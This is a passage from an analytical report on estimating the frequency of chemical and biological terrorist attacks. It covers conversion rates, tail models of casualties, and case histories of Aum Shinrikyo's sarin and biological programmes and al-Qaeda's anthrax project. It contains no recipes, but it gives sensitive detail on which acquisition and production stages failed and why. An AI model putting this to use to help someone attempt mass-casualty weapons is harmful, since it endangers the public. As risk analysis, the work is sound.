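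His own correction shows how much judgement this can involve. He estimates that about 20% of people with a science degree could get past practical obstacles such as supplier checks and the police. But his model needs the rate for people who have already shown they can do the laboratory work, so he raises the figure. He gives the new figure as 50% in the text but uses 26% or 33% in the tables. Using 50% instead of 26% would nearly double the estimated attack rate for this group.

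Correcting for correlation can also produce an overestimate, because the later conversion rates depend on who passed the earlier stages and therefore change when a different mix of people starts trying. If only 5% of actors were able instead of 10%, the first conversion rate would fall to 0.135 and the true chance of passing all three stages would be 0.027. An analyst who updated the first rate but kept the old 0.43 and 0.71 would get 0.041, about 56% too high.

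### Stages with several routes

A group may be able to complete a stage in more than one way. For instance, it might buy a material, steal it or make it. If the group tries every route and the results are independent, its chance of completing the stage is:

P(stage) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₖ)

If a group tries three independent routes that work 20%, 10% and 5% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 32%. A group that tries only the best route has a 20% chance, and a group that picks one at random has about 12%. The analyst therefore needs to know how many routes a typical group tries, as well as how often each one works.

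Trying another route also gives the police more time. Suppose the group tries the routes in order, and after each failure there is a 30% chance that the police stop it before it can try the next one. The overall chance then falls from 32% to 27%:

0.2 + (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1) + (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

Correlation raises the chance of passing several stages in a row, but it lowers the chance that at least one of several routes will work. A group that fails at the first route is more likely to be incompetent, and so more likely to fail at the others or at another attempt on the same route. In the example with two types of actor, the average chance of passing the first stage is 17%. With three independent attempts at that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 43%, but the true figure is 34%, because most actors who fail once have only a 10% chance on the next try.

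Perpetrators can also pursue different weapons as alternative routes to an attack. Clark and Guarrieri assume for simplicity that an adversary pursues one agent at a time, but in 51 of Binder's 593 events the perpetrators explored both chemical and biological agents. Counting the chemical and biological efforts in such an event as separate attempts would make them look more independent than they were.

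*Targeting by Transnational Terrorist Groups* (2010) uses a Markov chain to model how plotters choose between paths. A plot starts in one country and either leads to an attack there or in another country, or is abandoned. The expected number of attacks on a target is the total number of plots expected to reach it from all countries. Each path has a cost, and plotters are more likely to take a lower-cost one. Raising the cost of one path would therefore shift some plots to others, and an analyst can't represent that shift by lowering a single conversion rate.

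### What one foiled plot changes

News that the police have stopped a plot is evidence both that the danger is greater than analysts thought and that the defences work better. It adds an attempt to the record, which raises the estimated attempt rate, and a failure, which lowers an estimated conversion rate.

Suppose the attempt rate comes from *a* recorded attempts and the conversion rate from *n* cases. If an analyst discovers one more failed attempt in the years already covered, the estimated attack rate changes by a factor of:

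((*a* + 1) ÷ *a*) × (*n* ÷ (*n* + 1))

| Attempts behind the attempt rate | Cases behind the conversion rate | Change in attempt rate | Change in conversion rate | Change in attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | +33% | −2% | +31% |
| 20 | 20 | +5% | −5% | 0 |
| 50 | 5 | +2% | −17% | −15% |

The rate the analyst knew less about changes more. When both rates are estimated from the same cases, the changes cancel exactly. The first row might describe an analyst who knows of very few biological attempts but has a good deal of evidence on how hard the technical work is. One foiled plot would raise that analyst's estimate of the rate of attacks.

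If the plot happened in a new year, that year is also added to the observation period. An analyst who has recorded 20 attempts in ten years expects two in the next year. If only one occurs, the estimate becomes 21 attempts in 11 years, or 1.9 a year, so even the attempt rate falls slightly.

The analyst should record where the plot stopped. If police arrest a group after it has produced a weapon but before it can use it, the case raises the estimated conversion rate for production and lowers the estimated rate for use. If police arrest the group before it starts production, the case provides no evidence about whether it could have produced a weapon, so an analyst estimating technical difficulty should treat the case as unfinished.

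This distinction can greatly change the estimated rate. Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson (2017), in *Jihadist Plots in the United States*, identified 109 jihadist plots to use violence in the country between January 1993 and February 2016. Only 13, or 12%, were completed and successful. The authorities or others foiled 72% completely and 9% partly, which leaves about 20 plots that nobody foiled. If all 13 successes were among those 20, the success rate without interdiction was more than 60%.

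The foiled plots might not have done as well if left alone, because careless plotters are probably easier to catch. These interim figures also come mainly from attacks with ordinary weapons, where the technical stages are easier. Still, the figures show that a low rate of completed attacks can be a poor measure of the plotters' technical ability.

Analysts can sometimes estimate how soon a foiled plot would have led to an attack. Freeman and colleagues did this for two plots that police stopped in 2007, one against the Fort Dix army base and the other against New York's JFK airport. They compared the plots with the timing of the other attacks in their study and judged that each was probably two to four months from an attack. This assumes that the plotters would have followed the usual pattern, which Freeman and colleagues call "a big and perhaps problematic assumption". The estimates also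 don't show whether the attacks would have succeeded.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

Analysts usually combine the uncertainty in the separate rates by *Monte Carlo simulation*. They draw a value for each rate at random from its distribution, multiply the values, and repeat thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval for the attack rate. Righetti ran his model 100,000 times and found that its wide ranges came mainly from uncertainty about how many trained biologists would want to attempt an attack and how deadly the worst epidemics would be.

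Suppose an analyst has three conversion rates, each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The range for their product is then:

3^√3 ≈ 6.7

So the product could plausibly be 6.7 times higher or lower than the central estimate. Multiplying the three upper limits would instead give a factor of 27.

The mean of the simulated results will usually be higher than the median, because a few runs produce very large values. In this example it is about 60% higher. The mean is the right figure for the expected number of attacks, and a report that gives only the median will make that number look too low.

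The errors in the three rates may not be independent. If the same expert estimates all of them and tends to underestimate how hard each stage is, all three will be too high. In the extreme case where the errors always move together, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27, and its mean would be about four times its median. To allow for this, the analyst can draw the expert's bias once in each run and apply it to every rate. More runs of a simulation with independent draws won't correct the problem, since they only make its percentiles more stable.

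## From the use of a weapon to mass casualties

Many databases of plots record whether somebody used a weapon, but not how many people it harmed. An analyst needs the second figure to estimate the last conversion rate. If S(*x*) is the share of uses that kill at least *x* people, then:

attacks per year that kill at least *x* people = uses per year × S(*x*)

Analysts can estimate S(*x*) by counting when *x* is small, but when *x* is large they have to use a model to extrapolate from the record. The choice of model can change the answer more than any earlier step in the chain.

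### A few attacks cause most of the harm

The 284 attacks and attempted attacks in Binder's main database killed at least 546 people and injured at least 5,845. That averages about two deaths and 21 injuries each, but few were close to the average. Only 65 are known to have killed anyone, and 159 appear to have injured someone.

These totals limit how many of the attacks can have been large. If 65 attacks killed at least one person each and 546 people died in all, at most 53 attacks killed ten or more, at most four killed 100 or more, and none killed 1,000. The number of deaths is unknown for another 28 attacks, but someone would probably have recorded the toll if one of them had killed hundreds of people. The 284 include attempts in which the weapon failed, so dividing by all of them underestimates S(*x*) for attackers who managed to release something.

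Injuries are even more concentrated. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) used a different database, with 19 chemical or biological attacks between 1968 and 2006. They report an average of 274 casualties per attack, or about 5,200 in total, of which 5,012 are attributed to Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway. The other 18 attacks average about 11 casualties each. They acknowledge that the Tokyo figure is too high, but even if the true number were 1,000, that attack would account for more than 80% of the casualties.

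An attacker's motive is an imperfect predictor of harm. The 71 events in Binder's criminal database caused at least 3,180 injuries and 64 deaths, or about 45 injuries per event, although 23 of the events never reached an attempted attack. Binder found that some of the criminals hadn't intended to hurt so many people and either didn't know the likely effects or didn't care about them.

### Exposure, illness and death

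A weapon can work and still kill nobody. For a biological agent, the number of deaths depends on three quantities:

expected deaths = people exposed × P(illness, given exposure) × P(death, given illness)

In the Rajneeshee cult's 1984 attack on salad bars in Oregon, the first two were high enough to make about 751 people ill, but nobody died. The cult used salmonella, which seldom kills healthy adults. The epidemiological study of the outbreak, *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997), concluded that self-service food is vulnerable to this kind of attack. Turner, Marinconz and Shimp (2025), in *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, cite the case as evidence of what a small, motivated group can do with limited resources. The attack meets a threshold of 100 casualties but would not meet any threshold based on deaths. Adding it to Binder's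 record, which starts in 1990, would raise the number of injuries by 13% and leave deaths unchanged.

The anthrax letters of 2001 made far fewer people ill but killed five. Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues identified 22 cases in *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (2002). Eleven people had the inhaled form of the disease, including all five who died, and the other 11 had the skin form. The attack therefore falls three casualties short of 25, the lowest commonly used threshold for a mass-casualty attack.

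Many more people were exposed than fell ill. After staff opened a letter in a Senate office building, investigators tested 625 people and found anthrax in the noses of 28. None of the 22 patients worked in a senator's office, probably in part because exposed staff quickly received antibiotics. At the New Jersey centre that sorted the letters, two of the 170 employees present when the second batch came through (1.2%) became ill (Greene, Reefhuis and colleagues, 2002, *Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001*).

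The last conversion rate therefore depends on the defenders as well as the attacker. If doctors had recognised the disease later, the same letters would probably have killed more people. The rate also depends on things neither side planned. Twelve of the 22 patients handled mail for a living, but neither of the two senators named on the envelopes fell ill.

### When the attacker already has the material

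The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins had planned and carried out the anthrax attacks alone. Ivins was a medical researcher for the US Army, and he died in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*. The department's summary of the case, which the Harvard National Security Journal (2010) quotes, traced the anthrax to a single batch that Ivins had created and maintained, but no court ever tested this evidence.

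If the department was right, Ivins had already completed acquisition and much of production through his job. In the invented example from the first section, a group that has acquired material has a 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% chance of going on to use a weapon, while an insider who decides to attack and already has a finished weapon has a 20% chance. One such insider therefore adds as much to the expected number of uses as three or four groups that have only acquired material.

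An analyst can't check the 20% figure by counting everyone with legitimate access to dangerous material, because almost none of them want to attack anyone. Insiders already have access when they decide to attack, while outsiders decide first and then seek access. It makes more sense to estimate the insider attack rate separately, from the number of people with access and the chance per year that a given person decides to use it, and then add it to the rate for outsiders. Insiders may matter more than outsiders for advanced biological weapons, since Binder reports that sophisticated biological efforts have been extremely uncommon and limited to crimes involving insiders.

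### How a tail model works

Since no attack in Binder's record killed 1,000 people, counting can give only an upper limit for S(1,000). A tail model estimates it from the sizes of smaller attacks. The estimate by Clauset and Woodard of an 11–35% chance of at least one attack as large as that of 11 September 2001 comes from a model of this kind. They used 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks of all types from 1968 to 2007, and removed the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people, before fitting the model. The method has four steps:

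1. Choose the size at which the upper tail begins. The best fit was at ten deaths, which left 994 attacks.
2. Fit a curve to the sizes of those attacks.
3. Use the curve to calculate the chance that at least one attack kills 2,749 people or more.
4. Draw a new set of attacks at random from the original data, allowing repeats, and do the calculation again. Repeat this 10,000 times and average the results.

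The fourth step is called a *bootstrap*. It shows how much the answer depends on which large attacks happened to occur.

Their main curve was a *power law*, in which each tenfold increase in size makes an attack rarer by the same factor:

P(at least *x* deaths, given at least 10) = (*x* ÷ 10)^−(*α* − 1)

The exponent *α* was about 2.4, so attacks become about 25 times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. An attack that kills at least ten people has about a 1 in 2,600 chance (274.9^−1.4 ≈ 0.000385) of killing at least 2,749. With 994 such attacks, the chance that at least one is that large is 1 − (1 − 0.000385)^994, or about 32%.

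The full method gave similar results for the power law and lower ones for two other curves:

| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, tail starting at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, start of tail re-estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The range of 11–35% covers the four central estimates and is not a confidence interval. The confidence intervals for those estimates together run from 6% to 67%. Statistical tests couldn't show which curve fitted best, because the curves are close together over the attack sizes that have occurred and diverge only at larger sizes. A second database gave 53%, with a confidence interval from 12% to 85%.

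White (2013), in a *Discussion* of the paper, points out that the range sounds ominous over 40 years but amounts to only about 1 in 100,000 per day. The same range is equivalent to one attack every 90 to 340 years.

### Doubts about the model

The model treats each attack's size as an independent draw from a fixed distribution. White uses the assassination of US presidents to show how wrong forecasts based on this kind of assumption can be. Assassins killed three presidents between 1865 and 1901. A forecaster in 1902 who relied on the previous 40 years would have expected five more assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was only one. A forecaster in 1864 would have expected none over the next 40 years, and so would have missed all three.

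The intervals may also be too narrow. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (Cui, Rohe and Zhang, 2013) tested the method on simulated data with a known true probability. A 90% interval should contain that probability in about 90% of runs. The intervals met this standard in four of the six tests, but in the other two they contained the true probability in only 64% and 71% of runs. In one of those two, the method tended to overestimate the probability of very large attacks.

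Even with a perfect curve, estimating the chance of a very large attack requires a forecast of how many attacks to expect. For 2012–2021, Clauset and Woodard estimated a 4–12% chance of another attack as large as the one on New York if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, and a 19–46% chance if there were 2,000. They note that their data reflect past efforts to prevent attacks, so the estimates assume that those efforts continue.

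### Why bombs are a poor guide to other weapons

Explosives and firearms accounted for 87% of the attacks that Clauset, Young and Gleditsch studied, and chemical and biological weapons for 0.2%. A curve fitted to all the attacks therefore mainly describes attacks with explosives and firearms. When they fitted each type of weapon separately, the power-law exponent was 2.52 for explosives and 1.5 for chemical and biological weapons. With an exponent of 1.5, attacks at least ten times as large are only about three times rarer.

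That would make very large chemical and biological attacks surprisingly likely, but the evidence for it is weak. The exponent is estimated from 19 attacks, using injuries as well as deaths, and depends on the inflated figure for Tokyo. Clauset and Woodard also estimated the risk by weapon. They found a 2.3% chance of at least one chemical or biological attack as large as the one on New York over the 40 years, with an interval from 0% to 8.5%. The chance for explosives was higher, at 37%, because the heavier tail for chemical and biological weapons did not make up for the small number of attacks with them.

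Mohtadi and Murshid (2009), in *The risk of catastrophic terrorism*, compiled 450 chemical, biological and radiological incidents and fitted a different kind of tail model. They estimated a 28% annual chance of a day with at least 1,000 casualties from these weapons, compared with 56% for conventional ones. The ranking of weapons reversed at 10,000 casualties, with estimates of 8% for unconventional weapons and 3% for conventional ones.

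Mohtadi and Murshid called their analysis "at best crude", and the 28% estimate now looks too high. It implies about six such days between 2006 and 2024. Binder counts about 6,400 people killed or injured in the 35 years from 1990, including those in Tokyo, so six more attacks of that size are very unlikely to have happened. Mohtadi and Murshid also couldn't estimate the risk of large numbers of deaths, because nearly all their incidents had killed few people or none.

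Contagious diseases need a different model from bombs and chemicals because the people infected can infect others. Suppose an attack infects ten people. If each patient infects an average of 0.5 others, there will be about 20 cases in total, and if the average is 0.9, about 100. If the average is above 1, the outbreak may still die out by chance, but otherwise it grows until immunity, treatment or quarantine stops it. Most outbreaks may therefore stay small while a few become enormous, with little in between. A smooth curve fitted to the small outbreaks would not predict the large ones.

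State attacks provide some evidence of this pattern. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports that Japanese biological attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of 330 casualties each, but one led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. The paper also cites estimates of 4 million to 80 million deaths if a natural strain of influenza escaped from a laboratory and caused a pandemic. Such estimates have to be based on how diseases spread, because records of terrorist attacks include nothing similar.

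Millett and Snyder-Beattie used what they call a "naive power law extrapolation" to extend the exponent of 1.5 to attacks that kill 5 billion people. This gave a probability of 1.4 in 100,000 that any given attack would be that deadly. With the exponent of 2.4 for terrorism in general, the same calculation gives about 3 in 100 trillion. The extrapolation goes a million times beyond the largest attack in the data, which was chemical, while only a contagious disease could plausibly kill billions of people. They offered the result as a rough guess, and it shouldn't carry much weight.

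### Moving the threshold from 10 deaths to 1,000

The first section's example had 0.6 uses a year, 5% of which caused mass casualties. If "mass casualties" there meant at least ten deaths, attacks that deadly would happen 0.03 times a year. The table gives the yearly rates for higher death thresholds under each of the two exponents.

| Threshold | Attacks per year, exponent 2.4 | Average interval | Attacks per year, exponent 1.5 | Average interval |
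|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 0.03 | 33 years | 0.03 | 33 years |
| 100 deaths | 0.0012 | 840 years | 0.0095 | 105 years |
| 1,000 deaths | 0.000048 | 21,000 years | 0.003 | 333 years |

Raising the threshold from 10 to 1,000 deaths reduces the attack rate by a factor of about 630 with the first exponent, but by a factor of only 10 with the second. At 1,000 deaths, the two estimates differ by a factor of 63. By comparison, doubling the attempt rate would double each attack rate in the table and halve each interval.

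The exponent of 1.5 is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.2. Lowering it to 1.3 shortens the interval at 1,000 deaths from 333 years to about 130, and raising it to 1.7 lengthens the interval to about 840. Few of the groups that could kill ten people could kill 1,000, so an analyst who has evidence about what a particular group can do should use that evidence instead of either curve.

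## Aum Shinrikyo's programmes, stage by stage

Aum Shinrikyo left more evidence of precursor events than any other group. Between 1990 and 1995, this Japanese religious sect released biological material dozens of times without any known casualties, and killed 21 people in two attacks with the nerve agent sarin. Analysts still disagree about whether its history shows that such attacks are hard or that Japan was lucky.

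The most detailed account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the second edition of a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It lists 25 interviews with former members, 20 of them with two prisoners: Tomomasa Nakagawa, the leader's doctor, and Masami Tsuchiya, the group's main chemist. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, refused to take part. Tsuchiya could therefore defend his own work, while other people described Endo's. The study's contrast between a skilled chemist and a weak biologist may partly reflect this, although the casualties support the contrast.

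### From one murder to mass attacks

Aum grew out of a yoga school that Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in 1984. It had about 4,000 members by the end of 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts Aum's assets at more than $1 billion.

Asahara's interest in poisons began in November 1989, when he planned to kill a lawyer who represented members' families, in order to silence him. He asked his aides which poison was the most powerful. One suggested botulinum, but the group didn't have any, so they killed the lawyer, his wife and their baby son by other means. Three months later Aum spent about $7 million running 25 candidates for parliament. None won, and Asahara got only 1,783 votes. He concluded that ordinary people weren't worth saving and ordered his aides to obtain the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin.

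Danzig and colleagues found no sign that senior members objected to using poisons or germs once they had accepted killing. Bleek adds in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that about a dozen of them committed the crimes personally, which made it hard for any of them to leave.

### The biological programme

Endo collected bacteria from soil in northern Japan in the spring of 1990, and the group used them to produce hundreds of tonnes of liquid. It released the liquid 20 to 40 times between March and July. The targets included parliament, Narita airport and two US naval bases. Nobody fell ill and the police noticed nothing. One member fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms.

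Nakagawa tested the liquid on mice. He first told the interviewers that one mouse had died, probably not from the toxin, and later that more than 100 had died. He didn't think the toxin had killed them, but said Asahara took the deaths as proof that the weapon worked.

In October 1990 police arrested three leaders over a land purchase. Aum expected a wider search, so it removed all traces of its weapons work. Endo started again in 1992, this time with anthrax. In the summer of 1993 the group sprayed liquid from the roof of its building in Kameido, a district of Tokyo, and then made another 10 to 20 releases from trucks. Neighbours in Kameido complained about the smell. Police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the 1995 subway attack. The group also made three small attempts with botulinum between November 1993 and March 1995, all of which failed.

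*Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reports that the bacteria in a sample from Kameido matched a strain used in Japan to vaccinate animals. A 1999 survey looked for people who might have caught anthrax from the release and found none.

It is less clear why a group that wanted to kill people sprayed a vaccine strain. Bleek lists earlier explanations, including a mistake in ordering, a rehearsal and sabotage. But Nakagawa and another senior member said the people involved knew it was a vaccine strain and believed that Endo had made it deadly by "genetic engineering". Danzig and colleagues think Endo may have seriously tried to do this, though they stress that the evidence is fragmentary. Bleek finds it plausible that he tried, but thinks he almost certainly lacked the ability to succeed.

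Analysts also disagree about the stage at which Aum failed. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, writes that Aum "unsuccessfully attempted to acquire biological agents", and Bleek agrees that the group probably never obtained a virulent strain. Danzig and colleagues allow that Endo may have had one and then lost it. The Kameido tests can't rule this out, because they used a single sample from one site.

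If Aum never had a dangerous strain, its biological programme failed at acquisition, so it provides no direct evidence of how hard production would have been. If Endo had a dangerous strain and lost it, the programme succeeded at acquisition but failed at production. In either case, many databases would record a "use" because the group sprayed something.

Accounts of individual events conflict too. *Aum Shinrikyo: once and future threat?* describes a botulinum attack timed for the crown prince's wedding in June 1993, while Nakagawa remembered it as an anthrax attack. An analyst who merged the two accounts carelessly would count the same attack twice. The same article says that members went to Zaire to learn about the Ebola virus and, if possible, bring back samples. Danzig and colleagues found no evidence that anyone on the trip tried to collect samples.

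*Anthrax revisited* notes that investigators uncovered only a small part of the programme. There may have been other attempts, but a deadly one would have been hard to miss.

### The chemical programme

Aum started work on chemical weapons in the summer of 1990 and abandoned it after the arrests that October. In November 1992 Hideo Murai, a physicist who led much of the weapons work, set up a small laboratory for Tsuchiya. Tsuchiya equipped the laboratory to make sarin and produced a few grams about a month later, in July 1993.

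Murai then ordered about 70 tonnes of sarin. Front companies bought materials, and the group built a factory that eventually employed about 100 members. The United Nations put the cost of the building and its contents at $30 million. The factory never completed the production process, and the sarin for every attack came from laboratories. In the first edition of the CNAS study, Danzig and colleagues reported that the factory had produced a small amount of sarin, but they withdrew this claim after further interviews.

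Some analysts believed that Russia had supplied the method. Tsuchiya denied this, and Danzig and colleagues found no evidence for it, though they think Russian information may have helped with the factory's design. Help from a state would make Aum a poor guide to the conversion rate for groups working alone.

Aum first used sarin in November 1993 in a failed attempt to kill Daisaku Ikeda, the head of a rival religious movement. A second attempt in December nearly killed one of the attackers instead. In May 1994 members used sarin against a lawyer. The study calls this attack a failure, but *Other Violent Incidents*, from Japan's Ministry of Justice, says the lawyer suffered sarin poisoning.

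On 27 June 1994 the group attacked judges in Matsumoto with gas because it expected them to rule against it in a land dispute. The judges survived, but the gas drifted into nearby homes and killed eight people. Police overlooked Aum and suspected one of the victims after finding weedkiller in his house.

That winter, members attacked several people with another nerve agent, VX. Japan's Ministry of Justice records one murder with VX, in December 1994, and two attempted murders, although Bleek describes Aum's targeted assassinations with chemicals as "consistently without success".

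On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported traces of sarin near the factory. The group destroyed its finished sarin but hid some of the ingredients. In March it learned that police were about to search its buildings, and within two days Tsuchiya had made a new batch, about half as potent as the one used in Matsumoto. Members released it on the Tokyo subway on 20 March, killing 13 people. After that, Aum made only a few attempts, all with hydrogen cyanide, one of which injured four people.

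Aum Shinrikyo took 11 months to get from its first few grams of sarin to a mass-casualty attack. Its biological programme ran for five years without producing a working weapon.

### The casualties

Sources differ only slightly on deaths in Tokyo, but their figures for injuries vary by a factor of six.

| Source for the Tokyo attack | Killed | Injured | Basis for counting injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
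| Ballard, Pate and colleagues (2005), in *Chronology of Aum Shinrikyo's CBW Activities* | 12 | 1,038 | People with symptoms, graded by severity |
| Prosecutors' early figure, in the CNAS study | 11 | 3,796 | Used at Asahara's trial |
| Japan's Ministry of Justice | 13 | More than 5,800 | People who received benefit payments |
| Later figure in the CNAS study | 13 | 6,252 | Mainly people who sought compensation |

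For Matsumoto, Japan's Ministry of Justice counts about 140 injured, based on trial records, while Danzig and colleagues say 200.

These differences can decide whether an attack counts as a mass-casualty attack. Ballard and colleagues classify 17 of the injured in Tokyo as critical, 37 as severe and 984 as slight. Counting all the dead and injured puts the attack far above a threshold of 100 casualties. Counting only the dead and the critically or severely injured gives 66, which passes a threshold of 25 but not 100. A threshold of ten deaths would include the Tokyo attack but exclude the one in Matsumoto.

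### Why the chemists got further

Aum's chemical and biological programmes had the same leader, money and enemies, so comparing them is unusually informative. One difference was their scientists' training. Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry and learned most of what he needed from published work. Endo had studied viruses, but Aum's biological weapons relied on bacteria. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig argued that growing bacteria requires "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

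Danzig and colleagues think other groups would also find chemistry easier. Chemical ingredients have ordinary commercial uses, so a front company can buy them without attracting much attention. Chemists can also find out quickly whether a batch has worked. Aum's leaders, by contrast, never established what Endo had made, so he could blame the sprayers and carry on.

Secrecy made it harder for Aum to find the right people. When it needed a specialist such as a bacteriologist, it chose whichever trusted member seemed best suited to the job, whereas a company would have advertised. Aum also preferred to build its own equipment, partly to avoid attention, and much of it broke down.

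Endo owed his rank mostly to his religious standing and fundraising, and it protected his programme despite repeated failures. Tsuchiya was more capable but junior, and his superiors overruled him on technical questions. Some leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, who set impossible targets and often changed his mind. When interviewers asked why Aum had resumed its weapons work in 1992, Nakagawa said that everything depended on Asahara's mood.

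Police were slow to act against a registered religion, and no law in Japan banned making poison gas. The police pursuit was "remarkably lax", according to the study quoted by CNAS. Even so, the arrests in 1990 stopped both programmes, complaints about the smell in Kameido forced the group to move its anthrax work, and the group destroyed its best sarin because it feared a search.

Police pressure therefore sent Aum back to earlier stages several times without ending either programme. A model in which interdiction always ends an attempt would leave out both these setbacks and the effect of the planned police search in March 1995, which made an attack more likely in the short term but probably less deadly than a later one would have been.

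### One group, two programmes or 17 attacks

In a letter to Danzig, Nakagawa wrote that the botulinum releases of 1990 could count as 20 to 40 attacks, as one series, or as no attack, since the liquid contained no effective toxin. He preferred to count repeated attacks as one if they had the same target and used the same weapon from the same laboratory.

His list has 12 chemical attacks. The study's chronology has six biological attacks, counting each series as one. The November 1993 attack on Ikeda appears in both because the group used sarin and botulinum together, so the total is 17 separate attacks. Two of these, Matsumoto and Tokyo, killed or injured at least 100 people.

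| What the analyst counts | Number that reached use | Number that caused mass casualties | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Programmes | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Attacks, with each series counted once | 17 | 2 | 12% |
| Individual releases | 45–75 | 2 | 3–4% |

All four rates describe the same events. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* treats Aum's biological attacks as a single exceptional case, while START's database lists them as separate events.

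As with Binder's counts, each success rate should be applied only to an attempt rate that counts the same unit. Applying the group rate of 100% to Aum's 17 attacks would give 17 mass-casualty attacks instead of two. Applying it to one group correctly gives one successful group. To get the number of mass-casualty attacks, the analyst then has to multiply by the average number per successful group, which here is two.

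The rate also depends on what the attackers wanted. Nine of the 12 chemical attacks were attempts to kill one person, so they were unlikely to cause mass casualties. The other three had larger targets. The Matsumoto and Tokyo subway attacks succeeded, and the hydrogen cyanide attempts failed. If the biological releases count as failures to produce a weapon instead of as uses, the best estimate of the conversion rate at Aum's last stage is therefore 67%, though this is very rough because it is based on three cases.

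An analyst using court records would get yet another answer. Japan's Ministry of Justice lists the 13 cases in which a court convicted Asahara, and explains that prosecutors limited the charges to speed up the trial. Six of the cases were chemical attacks, all of which harmed somebody. None were biological, so someone with only this list would not learn of Aum's failed biological programme.

The 17 attacks form a single cluster, so they provide little more evidence about other groups than one case would. With Aum counted as one success in one trial, the beta-binomial model gives a 95% interval of 16% to 99% for the chance that a similar group would cause mass casualties. Even this estimate is too high, since analysts study Aum so closely because it succeeded.

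### Hard task or lucky escape

Leitenberg emphasises how little Aum achieved compared with Asahara's plan to start a war between Japan and the United States. Bleek concludes that bioterrorism is harder than people often claim. Aum had money, scientists, five years and inattentive police, advantages that most groups can't expect to have.

Steven Bucci of the Heritage Foundation drew the opposite lesson in Security Debrief's *A Retrospective Look at Chem Bio Terrorism* (2011). He thought Aum could have done far more damage and failed only because of luck and its "strange internal dynamics". Danzig and colleagues compare the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, and point out that the subway attack would have killed more people if Aum had kept its purer sarin. Nakagawa believed the group would have achieved mass production within a few years.

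Bucci's view is more convincing for the chemical programme. Aum had already obtained its materials, made sarin and killed people with it, so the remaining problems were mostly scale and delivery. A calmer organisation might well have solved some of them. But Nakagawa took part in the programme, and his forecast is a guess about a factory that had never worked.

For the biological programme, the first view has more support. Bleek calls the failure "over determined" because even with a virulent strain, Aum would have struggled to grow it, avoid infecting its own members and spread it effectively. Suppose a better group had an even chance of overcoming each of four such problems. Its chance of overcoming all four would be about 6%, compared with 50% if Aum had made only one fatal mistake.

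People who expect a better-run group to succeed tend to assume better managers than Aum's but equally lenient police. Danzig and colleagues think a factory the size of Aum's would now be less likely to escape notice, although smaller equipment has become easier to hide.

Aum's history alone can't settle whether it is hard to cause mass casualties with chemicals, because we also need to know how many similar groups tried and failed. Suppose a group with Aum's resources has a 10% chance of succeeding if the task is hard, and a 50% chance if it is fairly easy. If Aum was the only such group that tried, its success is five times as likely if the task is fairly easy. If ten such groups tried and only Aum succeeded, that record is about 40 times as likely if the task is hard. With these numbers, a single success favours the view that the task is hard once at least four groups have tried.

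Reader (2012) says in *Globally Aum* that security services still treat Aum as the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism. Their focus on Aum is understandable because few groups have left such a full record, but the failures of other well-funded groups should count just as much. Al-Qaeda is the obvious group to examine next.

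## The programmes of al-Qaeda and Islamic State, stage by stage

Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed over five years, but a US-led invasion cut short al-Qaeda's main weapons programmes in Afghanistan after about two and a half. Nobody knows how far al-Qaeda's programmes would have got, so an analyst has to decide how to count them. Al-Qaeda in Iraq and its successor, Islamic State, got further and used chemical weapons dozens of times.

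### The anthrax project

In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to a colleague that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies repeatedly expressed concern about how easy such weapons were to make. He thought finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to start. According to *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009), the programme began a month later with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

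Al-Zawahiri recruited Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani government research council. Ahmed travelled to Europe and wrote back that he had failed to get a dangerous strain of anthrax or any vaccine. He also complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri was unhappy with Ahmed's results and attitude, and dropped him in 2000.

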